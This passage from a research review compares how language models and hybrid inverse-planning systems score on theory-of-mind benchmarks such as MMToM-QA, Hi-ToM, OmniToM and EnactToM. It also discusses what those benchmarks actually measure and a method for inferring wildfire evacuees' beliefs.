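| GPT-4o alone | 55.7 | 32.3 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 96.0 | 57.0 | – | 92.0 |
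| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| People | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 | – |

GPT-5.4 alone beats AutoToM with GPT-4o on MuMA-ToM and Hi-ToM, and does slightly better on MMToM-QA's belief questions, but it does no better than guessing on the goal questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash also struggles with goal questions, mainly those about a container that a person opens and closes again. Alone, it answered only two of these 75 questions correctly, as many as GPT-4 did in the text-only test of 2024. With PIP-ToM, it answered 74 correctly, which accounts for 24 of the 34 points that PIP-ToM added to its goal score. On goal questions about people with false beliefs, Gemini did slightly better without PIP-ToM.

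The official answers to the container questions are open to dispute, since people who had only the text agreed with them 65% of the time. But uncertainty alone can't explain Gemini's near-zero score, so the model must be making the familiar mistake of choosing the object that the person saw and left behind.

A fair test compares a hybrid with its backbone model alone, and by that measure hybrids help newer models less. PIP-ToM raised GPT-4o's scores by 29 points on MuMA-ToM, 51 on MMToM-QA and 45 on Hi-ToM. It raised GPT-5.4's by about 9, 22 and 9 points, partly because GPT-5.4 had less room to improve. AutoToM added 39 points to GPT-4o on MMToM-QA, but only 12 to 13 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in the *MindZero* study, which some of AutoToM's developers wrote. The models that Potash tested for consistency are newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so hybrids may add even less to them.

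It is less clear whether the long chains of thought in reasoning models caused the progress. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* compared ordinary and reasoning models on Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. ToMATO asks about the mental states of language models playing characters in a conversation, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. Each cell gives the ordinary model's percentage, then the reasoning model's.

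| Ordinary and reasoning model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |

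The reasoning models scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every one on ToMATO and higher in two of the five on Hi-ToM. More reasoning also seemed to hurt performance on Hi-ToM, where o3's score fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. The researchers conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

This may be at least partly because some models ran out of space before reaching an answer. The researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, wherever they could change the setting. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM are concentrated between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, which is consistent with the limit being the problem. Although reasoning models had no reliable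 advantage under these conditions, the study doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model worse at understanding people.

### What the benchmarks measure

The same study found that answer options can mislead a reasoning model. Removing the list of possible locations from Hi-ToM questions raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with reasoning from 48.1% to 62.9%. Qwen3-8B without reasoning did slightly worse. In the example in *To Think or Not To Think*, the model looks for reasons to accept one of the options when it has them, but works through the story in order when it doesn't. BIP-ALM, LIMP and AutoToM would need to be modified to take the test without options, because they get their hypotheses about the mental state in question from those options.

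A more serious criticism is that the benchmarks may require little inverse planning. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* tested this with PDDL-Mind, which has no inverse planner. A language model translates the story into a starting state and a list of actions in PDDL, the planning language NIPE and LIRAS also use. The researchers wrote one set of rules for all the benchmarks, with seven actions (move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell) and a record of what each person has seen and heard. A program carries out every action the rules allow and skips the rest. The language model then answers the question from the resulting record.

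With GPT-4o, PDDL-Mind scored 88.3% on MMToM-QA and 88.8% on MuMA-ToM, ahead of AutoToM on both. It needs only three language model calls per question, while AutoToM needs about 27. Without the program that carries out the actions, its scores fell to 77.4% and 79.6%. The researchers argue that such benchmarks mainly test whether a model can parse a story and keep track of events. They examined 40 of PDDL-Mind's errors and attributed 13 to a faulty record and 27 to reasoning about beliefs or hypothetical situations. Since PDDL-Mind gets about 12% of questions wrong, this suggests that reasoning failures affect only about 8% of questions.

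This argument depends partly on what counts as theory of mind. PDDL-Mind's record includes what each person has seen. Working that out is the percept step of the food-truck model, so a system that does it has already done some of the mind-reading. The comparison with AutoToM is also uneven, because PDDL-Mind started with a world model that suited the benchmarks. When GPT-4o had to write the rules as well, it scored 74.9% and 78.9%, below AutoToM on both benchmarks.

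PDDL-Mind scored 80.0% on FANToM and ThoughtTracing scored 54.7%, but this gap is even less informative, because the first figure is an average over separate questions and the second uses the benchmark's stricter measure.

Liao and colleagues also tested a version of PIP-ToM that skipped the Bayesian calculation whenever its rules could match the answer options directly to a character's record. This helps to separate the questions that need inverse planning from those that don't. The rules covered 290 of the 300 belief questions on MMToM-QA and 199 belief questions on MuMA-ToM, and answered all of them correctly.

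Matching did much worse on goals. On the 185 MMToM-QA goal questions that the rules covered, it scored 66.0% and the full system scored 88.1%. On MuMA-ToM's questions about what one person thinks another wants, the scores were 76.0% and 96.7%. The criticism seems right about most of the belief questions, which require little more than an accurate record of who saw what, but the goal questions still benefit from a calculation that weighs rival explanations of behaviour.

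### Asking for every belief, or for an action

A model can answer one question about a story correctly and still get other beliefs in the story wrong. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box but wrongly infer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had language models write out the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 short stories to expose such errors.

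The best model reached an F1 score of 61.6%, which combines the share of the model's listed beliefs that match the reference list with the share of reference beliefs that it found. Classifying beliefs from a list was easier, with a best accuracy of 86.0%, but models had trouble judging which characters had access to a piece of information. Pi and colleagues found the same kind of mistake in the transparent-bag stories.

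The low extraction score calls for some caution because it partly measures agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the reference lists. A model loses marks for listing a reasonable belief that Claude left out. Bawatneh and colleagues chose Claude after comparing several models' answers with human annotations of 21 other stories.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use what they know about others. Several agents share a simulated house, but they know different facts, may be unable to enter some rooms, and can send only a limited number of messages. To succeed, an agent must work out which partner needs which information. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all their information from the start, so failures should not come from trouble moving around or handling objects.

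None of the seven language models tested completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 3.3% of individual attempts, although it correctly answered 44.2% of direct questions about what other agents knew. The researchers conclude that models can report another agent's beliefs without being able to act on them.

The pattern is less consistent on the easier tasks, where Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the direct questions correctly. The zero on the hard tasks is also partly because a coding agent wrote them from examples, 90% of which frontier models had already failed. The percentages are also based on only 40 tasks at each level of difficulty. The test still poses a problem that multiple-choice questions leave out, and a hybrid that only infers mental states could not solve it without a second planner to choose its own actions.

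Some of the evidence for hybrids avoids these faults. LaBToM and LIRAS had to reproduce people's graded ratings, so they could not succeed by picking the most familiar-looking option. LIRAS did poorly without its inference engine, which showed that a record of events would not have been enough either. AutoToM and MindZero also guided household helpers, which lose time when the inferred goal is wrong. However, these tests cover only small grid worlds and a few household chores.

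### Beliefs that people reported themselves

Graded ratings also come from onlookers, who may be wrong about what the person was thinking. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoToM and its own method with what people reported about themselves, using surveys of residents affected by the 2019 Kincade Fire in California and the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado. The residents described their reactions to an official warning, to a warning from someone they knew, and to seeing signs of fire. For each, they rated six beliefs, such as "I might become injured" and "My home would be damaged or destroyed by fire", from 1 to 5.

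The new method treats each belief as true or false of a resident, which gives 64 possible combinations. A frozen Qwen model with eight billion parameters converts descriptions of the situation and the beliefs into lists of numbers. Training learns how to turn these into a weight for each belief and for each pair of beliefs:

P(combination of beliefs) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the beliefs + sum of the weights of the pairs)

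The weights for pairs allow for the fact that someone who expects the neighbourhood to burn will probably expect to lose her home too. Another trained component predicts what the resident does. Training uses the residents' actions but not their belief ratings, and it maximises much the same quantity as MindZero's reward:

objective = average ln P(action | beliefs) − divergence between the beliefs inferred with and without knowledge of the action

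Rank correlations between the inferred beliefs and the residents' ratings ranged from 0.18, for "I might die", to 0.41, for damage to the neighbourhood. The method predicted about 92% of the final decisions to leave or stay. AutoToM's correlations were lower for most of the six beliefs.

AutoToM was at a disadvantage because it had no training on the surveys, while the new method had learned from how residents behaved in these fires. The result suggests that such training is useful, but it doesn't show that AutoToM's way of inferring beliefs is worse. Once trained, the new method predicts a resident's beliefs from what she saw and heard, not from her actions, and then uses those beliefs to predict what she will do.

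When Chen and colleagues removed the term that ties each learned belief to the language model's understanding of the statement, the correlations with all six ratings became negative. A high value now tended to mean that the resident did *not* hold the belief. The method still predicted most of the actions correctly, so behaviour alone did not determine what the learned beliefs meant, and the method needed the language model to get their direction right.

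The residents' ratings are also an imperfect standard. People completed the surveys after the fires, when they knew what had happened and what they had done, and either could have affected their memories. Most also rated their own risk of injury or death as low, which left little variation for any method to predict. These correlations are well below the 0.7 to 0.9 that hybrids often reach with onlookers' judgements. The two are not directly comparable, because averaging many onlookers' ratings removes much of the noise, while only the resident herself could report her own beliefs.
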